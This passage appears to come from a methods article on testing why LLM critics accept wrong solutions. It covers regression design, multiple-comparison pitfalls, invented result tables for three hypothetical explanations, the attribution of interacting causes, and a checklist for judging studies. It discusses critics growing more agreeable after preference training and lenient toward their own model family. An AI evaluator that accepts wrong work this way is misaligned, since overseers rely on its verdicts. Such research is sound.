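| β_M·M | Effect of a shared mistake; M is the share of attempts that reached the same wrong answer as the solution |
| u, v | Some problems, and some solutions to the same problem, fool every critic more than others |
| w·T | Training may matter more on some problems than on others |

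With codes of −½ and +½, β_T is the effect of training averaged over plain and polished text. It would be the effect on plain text alone if the codes were 0 and 1, and readers often confuse the two effects.

u, v and w are random effects, so the regression estimates how widely they vary instead of treating each one as a separate quantity of interest. Leaving out the term for individual questions loses much of the benefit of pairing. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, compared six models on 1,497 shared questions. The standard error of a difference between two models was 0.0157 with a random effect for the subject alone, and 0.0130 with one for the question as well.

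The experimenter fits the regression with and without M. If β_F is large without M and close to zero with it, shared mistakes explain the family effect. The experimenter then fits the same regression, without M, to the correct solutions. A factor that only moves the threshold will have a similar coefficient in both fits without M.

Comparing four critics in pairs takes six tests, and any of them could show a difference by chance. When Mandujano Reyes simulated four equally good models on 400 shared questions, uncorrected tests found at least one false difference in 19% of simulations. The experimenter should name one main comparison in advance and correct the others for multiple comparisons.

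### Three worlds

The table gives the percentages the study might find in three hypothetical worlds, each with only one true explanation. Unless a row is marked otherwise, the percentages are false acceptance rates for plain solutions with no label. Differences of one percentage point are noise.

| Comparison | Agreeableness | Shared errors | Inability |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT critic → DPO critic | 30 → 45 | 35 → 35 | 39 → 39 |
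| Correct solutions rejected, SFT → DPO | 20 → 11 | 25 → 25 | 15 → 15 |
| Plain → polished | 38 → 39 | 35 → 35 | 39 → 40 |
| Labelled as another model's → as the critic's own | 38 → 38 | 35 → 36 | 40 → 39 |
| Unrelated generator → related generator | 37 → 38 | 28 → 42 | 39 → 39 |
| Critic alone is right / reaches a different wrong answer / reaches the same wrong answer | 27 / 45 / 45 | 20 / 20 / 75 | 15 / 55 / 55 |

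In the first world, preference training makes critics accept more of both correct and wrong solutions. Their sensitivity stays the same (d′ is about 1.37 at both stages), so only the threshold has moved. The critics were told that half of the solutions were wrong, so a sensible default is an unlikely cause. The last row could be misleading on its own, because these critics also accept more wrong solutions when they can't solve the problem, where agreeableness can have a larger effect.

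The second world has a family effect of 14 points, and the last row accounts for all of it. Critics accept 75% of wrong solutions whose answer they reach themselves and 20% of the others. If they reach the same wrong answer for 40% of a related generator's wrong solutions and 15% of an unrelated one's, the expected rates are

- related: 0.40 × 75% + 0.60 × 20% = 42%
- unrelated: 0.15 × 75% + 0.85 × 20% ≈ 28%

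In the third world, only the critic's ability to solve the problem matters. A critic that gets the problem wrong accepts 55% of wrong solutions to it, whether or not it made the same mistake. The link between failing to solve a problem and accepting wrong solutions is still a correlation, since wrong solutions to the problems a critic can't solve may also contain subtler errors. The best check uses problems that one family can solve and the other can't. Both families judge the same solutions to these problems, so subtler errors can't explain a difference in their acceptance rates, though a difference in general leniency still could.

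### When two causes interact

Real results may be less tidy. Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, followed two model families from the base checkpoint through SFT to DPO and found that training made them more swayed by length when they chose between short stories. Suppose that polish and preference training strengthen each other in a similar way, with these false acceptance rates:

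| | Plain | Polished |
|---|---|---|
| SFT critic | 20% | 25% |
| DPO critic | 30% | 55% |

The DPO critic's false acceptance rate on polished solutions is 55%, 35 points higher than the SFT critic's rate on plain ones. Removing the polish would lower the rate to 30%, eliminating 25 of the 35 points, or 71%. Going back to the SFT critic while keeping the polish would lower it to 25%, eliminating 30 points, or 86%. The two shares add up to 157% because both include the 20 points that arise only when the DPO critic judges polished solutions.

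Adding each cause separately to the baseline, the SFT critic on plain text, gives different shares. Polish alone raises the false acceptance rate by 5 points, and preference training alone raises it by 10. Those are 14% and 29% of the total rise, or 43% together. The other 57% appears only when both causes are present. Epidemiologists have the same problem with diseases that have several causes. *Disease Attribution to Multiple Exposures Using Aggregate Data* points out that the shares of cases due to each exposure can add up to more than 100%.

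Averaging the two calculations attributes 15 points to polish and 20 to training, which add up to 35. But this splits the joint 20 points equally, and the data don't require an equal split. Publishing all four rates is better, because a developer who can rewrite solutions in plain prose before the critic sees them needs to know about the 25 points, regardless of how much of the 35 is attributed to polish.

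The regression coefficient cannot replace those four rates. Suppose polish raises false acceptance from 10% to 20% before preference training and from 50% to 65% after it. The rise is 5 percentage points larger after training but smaller on the logit scale (0.62 against 0.81), so β_TP is negative. Data Colada, a blog about research methods, warns that the sign of an interaction in a logistic regression can differ from the sign of its effect on the probability.

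### A checklist for judging a published study

1. Did the critics also judge correct solutions, with the same changes made to them? Lukassen and colleagues added made-up citations to answers and tested eight models that return probabilities instead of text. When the citation was on the worse of two answers, the typical model's accuracy rose from 66% to 81%. When it was on the better one, accuracy fell to 41%. The models were avoiding citations, and the first result alone would have looked like better judgment.

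2. Is there a blind condition that differs from the labelled ones only in leaving out the author? Without it, a gap between "your own" and "another model's" doesn't show which label changed the verdicts.

3. Are the errors equally hard to catch? In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, the two selections in a pair had blind ratings within 0.25 points of each other overall and within 1 point on every criterion. For wrong solutions, the equivalent is to match them by how often critics outside the experiment accept them.

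4. Did the critics first try the problems alone? If they didn't, neither a family effect nor a training effect can be separated from a difference in what the critics know.

5. How many different wrong solutions are there? The number of verdicts can be many times larger and says little about precision.

6. Did the researchers fix the prediction and the analysis before they saw the data? *From Leniency to Suspicion* first found its effect of the poster's job after trying three sizes of OLMo-2, of which only the largest showed it. The effect there was 0.043 on the z scale, and it shrank to 0.033 and then 0.023 in later runs with rules set beforehand. It survived, but the first estimate was nearly twice the last.

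7. Does the conclusion go beyond what the researchers varied? Chen and colleagues point out that their five critics differ in size, developer and training all at once, so the experiment can't show what makes a critic robust. *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (2026) is stricter still, and counts any change of checkpoint, prompt template, scoring instructions or decoding settings as a new judge. If the DPO critics in the invented study turn out more lenient, the result supports a claim about preference training in pipelines A and B. A claim about preference training in general would need more pipelines, and a claim that raters' liking for agreement is the cause would need a second DPO run with different preferences.
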